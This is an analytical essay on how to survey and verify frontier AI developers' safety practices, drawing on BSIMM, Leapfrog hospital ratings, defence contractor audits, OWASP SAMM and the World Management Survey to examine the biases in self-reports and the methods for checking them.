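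The table does not show that OpenAI allows more outside scrutiny than Anthropic, because the two testers examined different risks and each company may have had other testers on other terms. For the earlier GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI listed outside alignment tests by both the UK institute and Apollo Research. Public documents can show that a company carries out an activity but can rarely rule it out, because the company may have arrangements it has never announced. An assessor working inside the company could fill in most of the open cells by reading the contracts with testers and comparing the identifiers of the tested and released versions.

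### When nobody does enough

If no interviewed company lets outsiders delay a release, BSIMM's rule of listing only observed activities keeps that activity off the list. The hardest objection to a descriptive survey of AI developers is therefore that it will make a field look mature even if nobody in it does enough.

Suppose assessors find 40 activities across six developers, and the best company does 36 of them, for a score of 90%. If containing the most serious risks would take another 20 practices that nobody has adopted, the same company would score 60% against all 60, but readers of the survey would not know this. The problem could be severe for AI, given that no company got more than a D+ for existential safety in the Future of Life Institute's latest index.

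The list of activities could also become less demanding as companies weaken their practices. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Axios described the voluntary safety system as eroding before governments had put a durable alternative in place. All four companies were among the eight that METR had credited in December 2025 with conditions for halting development. A policy can keep such a condition but make it depend on what competitors do, and a simple count would still include it. If researchers then loosened the description of the activity to fit current practice, the survey data would no longer show that the commitments had weakened.

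In 2009, McGraw and colleagues insisted that BSIMM's activities were "actual practices", not best practices. Even if a survey of AI developers used the same label, a legislator would probably still take a score of 90% as good news.

One remedy is to publish a second list, of practices that experts have proposed and assessors have looked for but not yet found. Each entry should have the same kind of testable description as an ordinary activity, and name whoever proposed it. A legislator learns much more from "Let outsiders delay a release: 0 of 6 companies" than from a survey that omits the practice. Once an assessor finds a practice at a company, it moves to the main list. Until then, it does not count toward companies' scores, so that the main survey remains descriptive.

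Researchers who choose what goes on the second list are still making a prescriptive judgment, and they should admit this. They could rely less on their own opinions by accepting any proposal that has appeared in a published standard, a law or a survey of experts. Some of GovAI's less popular statements, such as the one about notifying other developers, would qualify.

The other remedy is to print somebody else's minimum standard beside the counts. For example, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to have qualified outside evaluators assess their models for systemic risks. The code makes exceptions if a model is already proven to be comparably safe or if the company cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. Its examples of adequate access for evaluators include access to the model versions with the fewest safety measures.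 A survey could print this requirement beside the number of companies that give outsiders an unguarded version, so that readers could compare the two.

The Future of Life Institute gives its reviewers the relevant parts of the EU code and of state laws in California, New York and Illinois as background, but doesn't use them as grading thresholds. With an outside standard, researchers don't have to decide how much is enough, but the standard can be too low. If every company met a weak legal minimum, the survey results would look misleadingly reassuring.

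The two remedies work best together, but a survey with room for only one should publish the list of practices not yet found, because that list shows the gaps even in areas that no law or standard covers.

### Company, laboratory or release

An assessor also has to decide whether to mark each company or each model release. A company may submit one model for external testing and not the next, as Anthropic did when it gave the UK institute Mythos 5 but not Mythos 5.1. A single mark for the company would hide this. But securing the weights and protecting staff who report problems are continuing practices that do not belong to any particular release.

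The unit of assessment should be the organisation that decides whether to release a model, with a separate record for each major release. Each continuing practice gets one mark. For a practice tied to releases, the organisation gets credit only if it carried out the practice for every major release in the past year. This follows BSIMM, which counts security gates only if they apply to every project. The assessor also keeps the marks for individual releases.

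The wording of an activity still matters under this rule. If it requires tests by a government institute, leaving one out of the testing of Mythos 5.1 could mean Anthropic gets no credit. If it requires tests by any outside organisation, METR's work could be enough, since Anthropic cited METR's testing in its assessment of Fable 5.1.

It can be hard to decide what counts as one release. For example, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model but have different safeguards. An assessor could mark tests of the model's abilities once for both and the safeguards separately for each.

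Some developers are part of a much larger company. The Future of Life Institute, for example, grades Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud rather than all of Google or Alibaba. The laboratory may run the model tests while the parent company runs the data centres and writes the whistleblowing policy. The assessor should credit the laboratory with a parent company's practice only after confirming that the practice covers the laboratory's own models and staff.

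### Who counts as a frontier developer

It would be a mistake to survey only the companies that have promised to manage severe risks, because this selects companies partly by the behaviour that the survey is meant to measure. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. Surveying only the twelve companies whose published frameworks METR compared would have the same problem.

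The Future of Life Institute chose nine companies mainly for the capability of their models, and only five of them are among METR's twelve companies with published frameworks. Choosing by published framework instead would leave out the other four, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, and would add companies such as Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA. The share of surveyed companies with a framework would then be 100%, but only because of how the companies were chosen. BSIMM has a milder version of this problem, since it assesses only firms with a software security group.

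Eligibility should depend on what a company builds. A workable rule would include every company above a set position in a published model ranking on a fixed date, plus any company that recently ranked that high and is still training new frontier models. The Institute's method is close to this, but it also has a regional requirement. That requirement broadens coverage but can admit a company that would not qualify on capability, so a survey that uses it should report which companies qualified only through it.

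The rule also needs some tolerance for companies near the threshold. Companies joining and leaving would distort the counts even more than in BSIMM, because each company in a survey of nine accounts for 11 percentage points. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten when the Institute made its selection in April 2026, but the Institute kept it for one more edition because of its sustained investment in research. DeepSeek released a new model, V4, after the cut-off date.

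Another weakness of leaderboards is that they rank only models that outsiders can use. A company that kept its best models for its own staff could drop in the ranking while its internal risks grew. Authors should be able to add such a company based on other evidence if they publish their reasons.

### When an activity does not apply

Open-weight developers can hardly prevent customers from training away a model's safeguards. They will object if the assessor marks this activity as absent, as Mistral did, but marking it as not applicable lets a company improve its percentage by giving up control of its model.

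Rewording the activity around its purpose often avoids the choice. "Before release, test how easily someone could remove the safeguards by further training" applies equally to open and closed models. The survey can still count how many companies restrict further training, without having to treat this as the only way to deal with the problem.

Some exemptions will remain, because a company that has not released a model in the past year cannot have tested one before release, though it may still have practices for using models internally. The description of each activity should state in advance the conditions that make it inapplicable, and the assessor should decide whether a company meets them. Companies should not be able to exempt themselves by calling their models too weak to be dangerous, because they would need tests to know that. The published count should give both the number of companies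 to which the activity applies and the number assessed, such as "4 of the 6 companies to which this applies, out of 8 assessed".

BSIMM's experience is a good reason to start with one list of activities for both open and closed developers, and to split it only if the interviews show that it does not work. Its founders expected to need one model for software makers and another for financial firms, but found that the two groups' practices largely overlapped. That comparison involved only four firms of each kind, so it is weak evidence about AI companies.

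### How often to revise the list

Lists of AI safety practices go out of date quickly. METR first published its *Common Elements* in August 2024 and updated it that November. The December 2025 edition used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but the index in METR's *Published company policies* now lists version 3.1. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and revised it on three days that month. It published another card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), on 7 October and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

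Rewriting the list of activities this often would make trends impossible to follow. The Future of Life Institute publishes its index twice a year but kept all 35 indicators from the previous edition and added only two, so that readers can track how companies change. A survey could collect evidence on each major release but revise the main list only once a year. BSIMM's 42-month limit on the age of scorecards would be far too long here, and twelve months would be more sensible.

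New practices that come up during the year can go on a provisional list, and assessors can start looking for them immediately. When a practice moves to the main list, companies assessed before anyone was looking for it should be marked "not assessed" rather than "absent". Otherwise the practice can seem to spread simply because more companies have been assessed for it, as can happen with new activities in BSIMM. If a company weakens a practice, the list should keep the old description and add the weaker version under a new label, so that readers can see how many companies have moved from one to the other.

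## How companies' answers about themselves go wrong

Soon after launching BSIMM in 2009, its founders noticed that firms tended to recall doing more security work after hearing which activities were on its list. McGraw and colleagues called this a "Soviet revisionist history" problem. Someone at a firm would think an activity was a good idea, then wonder whether the firm had once tried it, then declare, "We've totally been doing that forever."

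The founders did not say how often this happened, so their remark is only an anecdote. It also describes only one fault of self-report, which is information that an organisation gives about itself and nobody else has checked. The people in the anecdote probably believed what they said. Wrong answers with other causes look different in the data.

| Error | Invented example from an AI developer | Effect on the score | How it would show |
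|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate overstatement | A manager reports a yearly attempt to steal the model weights, knowing that the company cancelled the last one | Up | Scores bunch at the level that earns a contract or a good grade, and drop sharply when outsiders check |
| Wishful memory | Staff remember a single trial of a practice as a routine | Up | Start dates move earlier from one survey to the next, and no records exist from before anyone asked |
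| Ignorance at head office | The policy team does not know that one group skips a test, or that another runs extra ones | Up or down | People in different jobs at the same company give different answers |
| Different readings of a question | One company counts paid testers as independent and another does not | Up or down | Companies with the same arrangements give different answers, and new wording changes the results |
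| Policy reported as practice | The company says that it tests every model because its safety framework says so | Up | Nearly everyone answers yes, but few can show dated records of the work |
| Refusal to answer | The company skips the questions on whistleblowing | Unknown | Blanks cluster on sensitive questions, or among companies that do badly on independent measures |

Readers can seldom identify the error from the answers alone. A company could get a perfect score by lying, by describing a policy that nobody follows, or by doing excellent work.

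### Hospitals with perfect scores

The Leapfrog Group, an American non-profit coalition of large employers that buy health care, runs a voluntary survey of hospitals. In 2004 it added a section in which hospitals report on their own safe practices. It ranked the hospitals by score, divided them into quarters and put the results online, where patients were likely to assume that hospitals in the top quarter were safer.

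Leslie Kernisan of the University of California, San Francisco, and colleagues tested that assumption, as Medical Xpress' *Higher hospital safety rating not associated with lower risk of in-hospital death* (2009) reported. They could identify 155 of the 1,075 hospitals that completed the 2006 section in a national database of hospital stays. These 155 hospitals had discharged about 1.8 million patients, including 37,033 who died. They adjusted the death rates for differences between patients and between hospitals.

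| Quarter of hospitals, by self-reported score | Adjusted death rate |
|---|---|
| Lowest | 1.97% |
| Second | 2.04% |
| Third | 1.96% |
| Highest | 2.00% |

The hospitals with the best scores had three more deaths per 10,000 patients than those with the worst, a difference too small to mean anything. Three shorter versions of the score did not predict deaths either.

Kernisan and colleagues thought that asking hospitals to report on themselves might not be an effective way to assess safety. But they warned readers not to conclude that the practices were unimportant or impossible to measure. Many patients die of the illness that brought them in, whatever the hospital does, so a useful practice could prevent some deaths without visibly changing the overall rate. So although the study shows that patients should not have relied on the ranking, it does not show that the hospitals' answers were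 false.

A later study by Shawna Smith, Jennifer Meddings and colleagues used outcomes closer to what the practices are supposed to affect. It compared hospitals' answers with their infection rates and with government penalties for high rates of infection or readmission, and found little relationship, according to the University of Michigan's *Honesty may not be the best policy for hospital safety grades*. Most participating hospitals had reported perfect compliance with most or all of the practices. When nearly all hospitals get full marks, their scores can predict little, even if every answer is honest.

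Meddings explained that points depended on whether hospitals reported having adopted certain protocols, "and not whether those protocols are actually followed". The hand hygiene measure, for example, covered hand-washing protocols, not how often staff washed their hands. A hospital could answer truthfully and still mislead a patient who saw only the grade, because the survey's questions and Leapfrog's use of the answers allowed policy to be mistaken for practice.

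Smith and colleagues offered two possible explanations for hospitals' high self-reported scores (Ready, *Self-Reported Quality Measures Don't Add Up, Study Says*, 2017). Hospitals with good scores may have been more willing to share them, or hospitals may have responded to a clear incentive to look good.

The grading rules made both explanations plausible. Safe-practice scores made up nearly a quarter of a hospital's overall grade if it answered, but Leapfrog used public data alone to grade hospitals that didn't. Because Leapfrog compared each score with the average, which was close to perfect, full marks raised a hospital's grade only a little, while anything less lowered it a lot. The researchers simulated what would have happened if the hospitals that didn't answer had reported low, average or perfect scores while their infection rates stayed the same. They concluded that a hospital with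 less than perfect scores was probably better off not answering. The published scores could therefore have been almost perfect even if no hospital lied, because honest hospitals with gaps in their safety practices didn't answer.

Leapfrog has since narrowed this part of its survey to two practices, both about safety culture (Leapfrog Group, *Factsheet*, 2026). To meet the standard for the leadership practice, a hospital must have carried out all 13 listed elements in the past 12 months. The time limit makes it harder to claim credit for something tried once, years ago. But a hospital that has done 12 of the 13 misses the standard, so it still has a reason to overstate what it has done.

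### Defence contractors' security scores

Death rates are an indirect check on what hospitals report. Auditors can check American defence contractors more directly, by inspecting their networks. A contractor that handles certain sensitive but unclassified information must meet 110 security requirements and, when it bids for work, attest that it complies or will comply.

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) began with 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million. It dropped 17 whose contracts had expired or who did not keep controlled unclassified information on their own networks. It found deficiencies at the other nine, including weak passwords and unfixed security holes. The offices that awarded the contracts had no process for checking security beforehand, and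 did not always know which contractors held the information.

Later audits had similar results. In 2022, the DoD Office of Inspector General reported that, of ten research contractors it assessed, five did not use automated controls to protect sensitive information on removable media, such as USB sticks, and four did not disable accounts that had long been inactive. The office's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) summarises five audits of 29 contractors in total. In four of the five, auditors found contractors that did not enforce strong passwords or a second proof of identity at login.

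These audits show that an attestation is weak evidence of compliance, but they don't show how often contractors misreport. The auditors didn't choose contractors at random, tested only some of the 110 requirements, and didn't compare their findings with the scores contractors had given themselves. A contractor that had promised to comply later may also have been telling the truth.

Some of the deficiencies may reflect different readings of a requirement. In 2019 the auditors wanted the Pentagon to require passwords of at least 15 characters and automatic locking after 15 minutes of inactivity. The official who replied for the Pentagon's chief information officer refused, arguing that federal rules prohibited this. One contractor responded to the audit by cutting its lockout time from 60 minutes to 30. If the Pentagon's own officials disagree about what counts as a strong password, a contractor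 can honestly claim to use strong passwords and still fail an audit.

The case of MORSECORP, a contractor to the US Army and Air Force, is harder to explain innocently. In January 2021 the company reported a score of 104 out of a possible 110. Outside reviewers it later hired found that it had implemented only about 22% of the requirements, or roughly 24 of the 110. According to Skadden's *Government Contractor Settles FCA Case Over Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Violations* (2025), MORSECORP knew the score was wrong when it submitted the score and did not correct it until mid-2023, a year after the outside analysis. The company paid $4.6 million to settle the government's claims, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*.

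We can't tell from one prosecuted case how common such lies are, but the case does show how deliberate overstatement appears in the data, as a nearly perfect score that collapses as soon as somebody else checks it. The score of 104 would have looked the same as an honest one without the outside analysis.

The Pentagon's rules already assigned "Low" confidence to a contractor's score for itself "because it is a self-generated score" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021). They also provided for assessments by government staff. The Pentagon then planned to make many contractors hire independent assessors from 10 November 2026, under a programme called Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC).

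In July 2026 the Pentagon suspended Phase 2 of its cybersecurity certification programme and began a 60-day review, saying it wanted to reduce cost and complexity for smaller contractors (Alspach, *CMMC*, 2026). Self-assessments continue (Wakeman, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day 'reform' review*, 2026). In October a Pentagon task force outlined short- and medium-term steps to address the programme's long-standing problems (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026). The Pentagon has found outside assessments hard to impose even though it can refuse to buy from contractors that will not accept them. People running a voluntary survey of AI developers can make no comparable threat.

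Kovacs (2026), in *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*, described two surveys by the security companies Kiteworks and CyberSheath. The headline's gap between contractors' growing confidence and what they can prove is what one would expect if they remembered wishfully or reported their policies as practice. But security companies also have a commercial interest in telling contractors that they are not ready.

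### A questionnaire made from BSIMM

For *Hvordan står det til med programvaresikkerheten i norske offentlige virksomheter*, Jaatun, Røstad and colleagues (2015) turned BSIMM's list into a questionnaire and invited 32 Norwegian public bodies with large digital projects to answer it. Only 20 replied, a non-response rate of 37.5%. This biases the results if the 12 that didn't reply did more or less for security than the 20 that did.

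The questionnaire in *Software Security Maturity in Public Organisations* (Jaatun, Cruzes and colleagues, 2015) turns BSIMM's activities into statements beginning with phrases such as "We have" and "We require". The researchers hid BSIMM's three levels from respondents and put variations of the same activity next to each other. They concluded that the public bodies excelled at compliance and policy but had much to improve in metrics, penetration testing and training developers.

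According to *Evaluating software security maturity using OWASP SAMM* (Fucci, Alégroth and colleagues, 2024), the 20 bodies reported an average of 44 of the 112 activities then on BSIMM's list, ranging from 9 to 87. These numbers look too high compared with those from BSIMM9, three years later, which covered only firms with a dedicated software security group.

| | Norwegian public bodies, 2015 | Firms in BSIMM9, 2018 |
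|---|---|---|
| Method | Questionnaire | Interviews by assessors |
| Organisations | 20 | 120 |
| Average share of activities | 39% | 29% |
| Lowest and highest number of activities | 9 and 87 | 5 and 79 |

One Norwegian public body reported more activities than assessors found at any of the 120 firms, most likely because it is easier to get credit for an activity on a questionnaire than in an assessment. Norwegian agencies could conceivably have done more for software security than banks and software makers that paid for an assessment, and the two lists of activities differ somewhat. The 12 bodies that did not reply may also have been the weakest, but non-response cannot explain the highest count.

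Respondents who never saw BSIMM's conditions could truthfully agree with some of the survey's statements and still fail BSIMM's test. One statement reads "We are able to make quick changes in the software when under attack." A firm that had planned and practised an emergency procedure could agree, but BSIMM gives no credit for a procedure the firm has only rehearsed. Another statement, about enforcing security gates and tracking exceptions, omits BSIMM's warning that rubber-stamp exceptions do not count.

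The strong results on compliance and policy are the least trustworthy, because activities in that area often consist of having a document, which makes it easy to confuse policy with practice. The public bodies were more candid about metrics, and follow-up interviews supported their answers. Fucci and colleagues write that in these interviews Jaatun's team often found no overall security strategy and no way to set and evaluate security goals.

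### Who fills in the form

Fucci and colleagues asked 17 employees of a company that makes a financial services platform to complete the questionnaire for OWASP's SAMM, which rates each practice from 0 to 3. The 90 questions took them 49 minutes on average.

The answers depended on the respondent's job. Software testers put the company at level 2 for testing against security requirements, while managers put it at level 1 or below. Managers gave the company its highest ratings for strategy and policy, though most of their colleagues saw little of either. Developers did not seem to know that the testing team ran penetration tests and had automated many of its checks.

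The groups were small, with three managers, three testers, eight developers, two people from operations and one architect. The company's security lead, a co-author of the study, picked them, so the results cannot show how managers or developers generally answer. But if the company had asked only one of these people to complete the form, its score would have depended on whom it chose. A developer would have lowered the score by not knowing about work that the testers did, and a manager might have raised it by giving credit for policies without knowing that they had little effect on anyone else.

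The researchers also held a three-hour discussion with seven employees and used their statements to fill in the same questionnaire. For most practices, this produced a lower score than the individual answers, with gaps of about one level in a few areas. People may have been too generous on the form, or they may not have mentioned everything in the discussion, since 90 questions are a lot to cover in three hours. Fucci and colleagues considered most of the gaps modest and recommended the form as a first step that takes few resources.

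They also asked people how confident they were in their answers, although about 40% of the replies to that question were missing. People gave the company higher scores when they were confident. Fucci and colleagues suggest that confident answers may be more precise, and recommend filtering out the others. This is risky in a survey that compares companies, because someone who has come to believe that "we've been doing that forever" will also sound confident.

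At an AI company, the policy or communications team would probably receive the questionnaire. Its members know what the company has promised in its safety framework, but they may not know whether engineers ran every test on the final version of a model or how often someone overrode a security control.

### When outsiders give higher scores

In SAMM's first benchmark report, OWASP found that third-party assessments scored consistently higher than self-assessments, which surprised SAMM's own veterans. If companies mainly overstated their practices, outside assessors should have given them lower scores than they gave themselves.

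The benchmark contains only 30 assessments. Outside experts did more than 80% of them, so at most five were self-assessments. With five firms, changing one firm's score by one level moves their average by 0.2, compared with an average score of 1.44 across all 30 assessments. One or two unusually weak firms could produce a noticeable gap, and OWASP does not say how large the gap was.

The self-assessments and outside assessments also weren't paired by firm. Most of the data come from large multinationals, which OWASP says tend to do better at governance. If these were also the firms that could afford outside assessors, the outsiders' scores would be higher even if the outsiders graded more strictly than the firms' own staff.

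OWASP suggests, among other explanations, that teams may treat an outside assessment as an audit and prepare for it, or that they may have assessed themselves first, fixed the gaps and then called in an expert to confirm their progress. The second explanation is especially plausible because both assessments could be accurate, with the firm doing less at the time of the self-assessment. It also means that the benchmark cannot show how a firm's score would differ from an outsider's for the same work on the same day.

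Preparation can also create the appearance of progress. OWASP warns that a team with a low score could quickly design a training programme or update its policies to look more mature. An outside assessor who accepts the new documents would make the same mistake as a company that reports policy as practice. An outsider who interviews many people may find work that a single respondent has never heard of, as at Fucci's company. An assessor may also be lenient toward a paying client.

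The benchmark is too small to overturn the evidence from hospitals and defence contractors, but it is a good reason not to discount all self-reports by the same amount. Cutting every company's own score by 20% would penalise those that had scored themselves strictly and still leave a company like MORSECORP with an excellent result.

### AI developers' statements and conduct

The Future of Life Institute has to take companies' official reports as truthful, but it still found several gaps between what AI developers said and what they did in 2025 and 2026. Some of these cases are much stronger than others.

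The Institute's reviewers thought the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but judged that Meta had undermined it by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement (a contract that forbids someone to criticise the company) and by suppressing dissent in other ways. A survey that asked only whether a company has a whistleblowing policy would record a yes for Meta and miss this. The Institute avoids the problem by rating a company's policy separately from its reporting culture and track record. An assessor would still need to read the agreement before deciding that Meta had broken its own policy, because a ban on public criticism does not necessarily stop employees from reporting safety problems internally or to a regulator.

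Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. Journalists later asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the model's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he did not know how the military had used it, but that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision.

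This reply may well be correct, and the Institute does not establish that Anthropic broke its rules. But an assessor could not use the reply to mark "enforces limits on military use" as present, because Amodei could describe the company's rule but not what had happened. A head office that does not know what its teams do has the same problem, except that in this case a customer has the missing information.

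Whether a company supports pausing AI development depends heavily on how one reads the question. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. According to the Institute, all three made their support conditional on well-resourced competitors in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on identical, verifiable terms. None committed to going first, and the proposals did not define what would trigger a pause or end it. The companies stated these conditions openly, so anyone who reported the three answers as a plain "yes" would be responsible for the error.

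More broadly, the Institute says that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverge from how the companies do business and from their positions on legislation. It concludes that the companies' stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". That conclusion is reasonable, but this evidence for it is weak, because a company can oppose a safety law and still test its models carefully. The Institute's own campaigning may also incline it to see opposition to a law as a sign of bad faith.

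An honest answer can also make a company look worse than a dishonest competitor. Google DeepMind disclosed in the Institute's survey that it had changed a model after the final safety tests. Another company that had made similar changes could have falsely answered that it released the version it had tested.

A company's silence is the hardest response to interpret. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the edition for which it stopped answering the survey, and the Institute found no evidence that the company had a meaningful safety team. xAI may have had little to report, but readers cannot conclude that from its silence alone.

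### What pushes answers up or down

The most obvious reason for a company to overstate its practices is money. A defence contractor needs an acceptable security score to win work, and hospitals can advertise a good Leapfrog grade if they pay a licence fee. AI developers have similar reasons to look careful, because corporate customers want suppliers they can trust and investors fear a scandal. These pressures grow if a survey publishes a total score for each company, since buyers can compare totals without reading anything else.

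Regulators can get companies to publish more policies without changing much else. The Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks as European and American compliance deadlines approached, but found that some of these frameworks lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or clear authority to make decisions. Surveys taken before and after such a deadline would probably show a large rise in activities that a company can prove with a document, and a smaller rise in those that require action beyond paperwork.

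Legal liability can push companies' answers in either direction. An American contractor that knowingly makes false claims to the government can owe three times the damages, plus a penalty that in 2023 could reach $27,018 per claim. Private citizens can sue on the government's behalf, so an employer that lies risks a lawsuit from employees who know the truth. These risks are a strong reason not to exaggerate in a government contract. An answer to a voluntary survey is not a claim for payment, so the same law would rarely apply.

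Fear of lawsuits can make companies' published answers look better, even though it also makes companies more cautious about what they claim. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over deaths, alleging that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm. A company's lawyers will not want it to state in writing that it never tested for such a danger, because families could use that statement in court. The company's lawyers may prefer that it give a vague yes or leave the answer blank rather than honestly answer no.

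Secrecy makes companies look worse than they are. A developer may protect its model weights very well but refuse to say how, because the details would help a thief. Companies may also keep quiet about safety methods that give them a commercial advantage. Even a security team that is willing to share may need permission. OWASP notes that multinationals have trouble getting legal approval to share their SAMM scores.

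Survey rules also create incentives to withhold answers. Leapfrog's grading gave some hospitals a reason not to take part. The Future of Life Institute gives developers credit for taking part but publishes their answers, so a developer with one embarrassing gap may do best by returning the form with that question blank.

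## Gathering evidence and checking it

An assessor who does not want to rely on a company's account of itself can use five main kinds of evidence. The table lists them roughly in order of increasing strength and cost.

| Evidence | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Promises with gaps, and statements that contradict each other | Policies that nobody follows, and good work that nobody announced | None |
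| Questionnaire | Wrong guesses about work that the company has not announced | Lies, wishful memory, misread questions, and anything the respondent does not know | One willing employee |
| Open interviews with people in several jobs | Misread questions, ignorance at head office, and policies that staff ignore | Mistakes that everyone at the company shares, and lies that staff have agreed on | A few hours from several teams, and permission for staff to talk |
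| Internal records | Wishful memory, wrong dates, and practices that have lapsed | Work that nobody wrote down, and records that the company withholds or tidies up | Logs, contracts and minutes, usually under a confidentiality agreement |
| Direct testing by outsiders | Safeguards that do not work, and released models that differ from the tested ones | How the company makes decisions, and any system the testers do not know about | The models themselves, sometimes with safeguards switched off |

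Interviews can cost far more than questionnaires. *International Data on Measuring Management Practices* (Bloom, Lemos and colleagues, 2016) compares the two methods for surveying factory managers and reports budgets of $400 to $500 per interview and about $35 per completed questionnaire.

Records and tests also expose a company's secrets. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests letting assessors read sensitive documents only on the company's premises. It also suggests copying the "clean teams" that firms use in mergers, whose members can see confidential information but take no part in decisions where that information would create a conflict of interest.

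The order in the table suits technical activities best. A dated signature can show whether a named executive approved a model's release, which no test of the model can do. For some organisational practices, an assessor can watch a drill as the equivalent of a test, such as staff halting a practice training run.

### How one mark can change

Suppose a survey lists the activity "Test the version that goes out". It counts as present only if a company runs its dangerous-capability tests on the model it releases, with the same safeguards as the release. An assessor examines an invented developer's latest release.

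| Evidence | What the assessor learns | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | The company's report on the model gives test results but does not identify the version | Unsettled |
| Questionnaire | The policy team answers yes | Present |
| Interviews | An engineer remembers that another team trained the model further after the tests | Absent |
| Internal records | Logs confirm the extra training, but also show that an automated system repeated every test two days before release | Present |
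| Direct testing | The public version answers dangerous requests that the tested version refused, because staff loosened a filter on launch day | Absent |

An assessor who stopped after the interviews would have given the right mark for the wrong reason, and might have advised the company to repeat its tests, which it was already doing. The problem was that staff could change a filter without triggering new tests. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift, where the model stays the same but the filters, tools or instructions around it change.

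Nobody in the example lied. Each person knew part of the story, and checking raised the mark once as well as lowering it twice.

Few surveys could afford to examine forty activities this closely, but an assessor can check a random sample. Suppose that interviews suggest a company does 30 activities, and that 5 of those marks are wrong. If the assessor picks 10 of the 30 at random and asks for records, the chance of missing all five errors is

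C(25,10) / C(30,10) = 3,268,760 / 30,045,015 ≈ 0.11

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The assessor therefore has an 89% chance of finding at least one error, provided that the records reveal it. If only one mark were wrong, the chance would be one in three. The company should not learn in advance which activities are in the sample, and an error in one practice area is a good reason to check the rest of that area.

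### The World Management Survey

How much an interview reveals depends on how the interviewer conducts it. Economists have worked on this problem since 2004 in the World Management Survey, which scores how well managers run their firms. *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices across Firms and Countries* (Bloom and Van Reenen, 2007) describes the first round, which covered 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Interviewers scored 18 practices from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), using a grid from a management consultancy. Scoring practices as better or worse makes the survey prescriptive, but a descriptive survey could use the same interviewing technique.

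The interviewers telephoned plant managers, who were senior enough to have an overview but still knew what happened from day to day. They asked open questions, such as how managers promoted employees rather than whether they promoted people for long service. On monitoring, an interviewer would ask how the manager kept track of production, then which measures the plant used, then whether a visitor walking round could tell how each person was performing. The interviewer kept asking for examples until they could give the plant a score. A plant that tracked things haphazardly got a 1, and one that tracked performance continuously and shared the results with all staff got a 5.

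Bloom and Van Reenen call their survey double-blind. The managers had agreed to help with "a piece of work" and did not know that they were being scored. They never saw the grid, so they could not tailor their answers to get a 5. The interviewers knew the firm's name and contact details but nothing about its finances, so its profits could not influence the score. This depended on choosing obscure firms, with a median of 675 employees, that the business press rarely covered. The interviewers were also paid per interview, so they had no reason to spend time researching the firms.

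Misleading people about the purpose of an interview needs a justification. In one case, a Stanford ethics committee accepted the deception because the researchers needed it to get unbiased answers, kept the data confidential and sent managers an explanation afterwards.

Fifty-four percent of the firms approached took part. Letters of support from Germany's central bank and the British Treasury helped, as did persistence. Interviewers also began with the least controversial subject, the factory floor, and left pay and dismissals for last.

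Interviewers each spoke to more than 50 firms on average, so the researchers could estimate which interviewers scored generously and adjust for it. They also adjusted for the circumstances of the interview. Scores were highest for senior managers on Friday mornings and lowest for junior managers on Monday afternoons.

To measure the remaining error, the researchers had a second interviewer speak to a different manager at 64 of the firms, usually at another plant. The two scores correlated at 0.73. The researchers attributed 25% of the variation in firms' average scores to measurement error, compared with 42% for individual practices. Errors partly cancel out in an average of 18 practices, but a survey that publishes a separate count for each activity lacks this advantage.

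Later repeat interviews agreed less well, with Bloom and colleagues reporting a correlation of only 0.51 across 222 firms. Questionnaires did about as well, with a correlation of 0.5 between the answers of different managers at the same American plant. The comparison slightly favours the questionnaires, because two plants belonging to one firm may really be managed differently. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since two managers who misread a form in the same way will agree. Bloom and colleagues still consider interviews more accurate because the interviewer can ask for examples, but interviews cost more than ten times as much and are unlikely to remove most of the error.

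### Whether the scores predict anything

The World Management Survey's great advantage over BSIMM is that its researchers compared its scores with independent data from company accounts. Moving from the lower to the upper quartile of management scores was associated with 3.2% to 7.5% higher productivity, depending on which other differences between firms the researchers controlled for. When firms were ranked by productivity instead, the gap between the lower and upper quartiles was 32%, so management scores could account for 10% to 23% of it.

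Firms with higher scores were also more profitable and less likely to go bankrupt the following year, although only eight firms went bankrupt. Thirteen of the 18 practices were individually linked to productivity on a fairly lenient statistical test. The other five showed no clear link, even though consultants had considered them good practice.

Bloom and Van Reenen do not claim that these figures show cause and effect. A productive firm may have more money to spend on management. Managers at successful firms may also describe everything more favourably, so the researchers checked whether firms whose productivity had recently grown scored higher. They found no significant link, which is some reassurance that the managers' mood did not explain the results.

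### What would work with a few famous companies

Open questions would work at AI developers as well as they do in factories. Employees who know which answer scores well may still be unable to describe the last time the practice happened, who was there and what they decided. Factory surveys interview plant managers, and the equivalent at an AI developer would be the head of a testing team or a senior security engineer, not the chief executive or the policy team.

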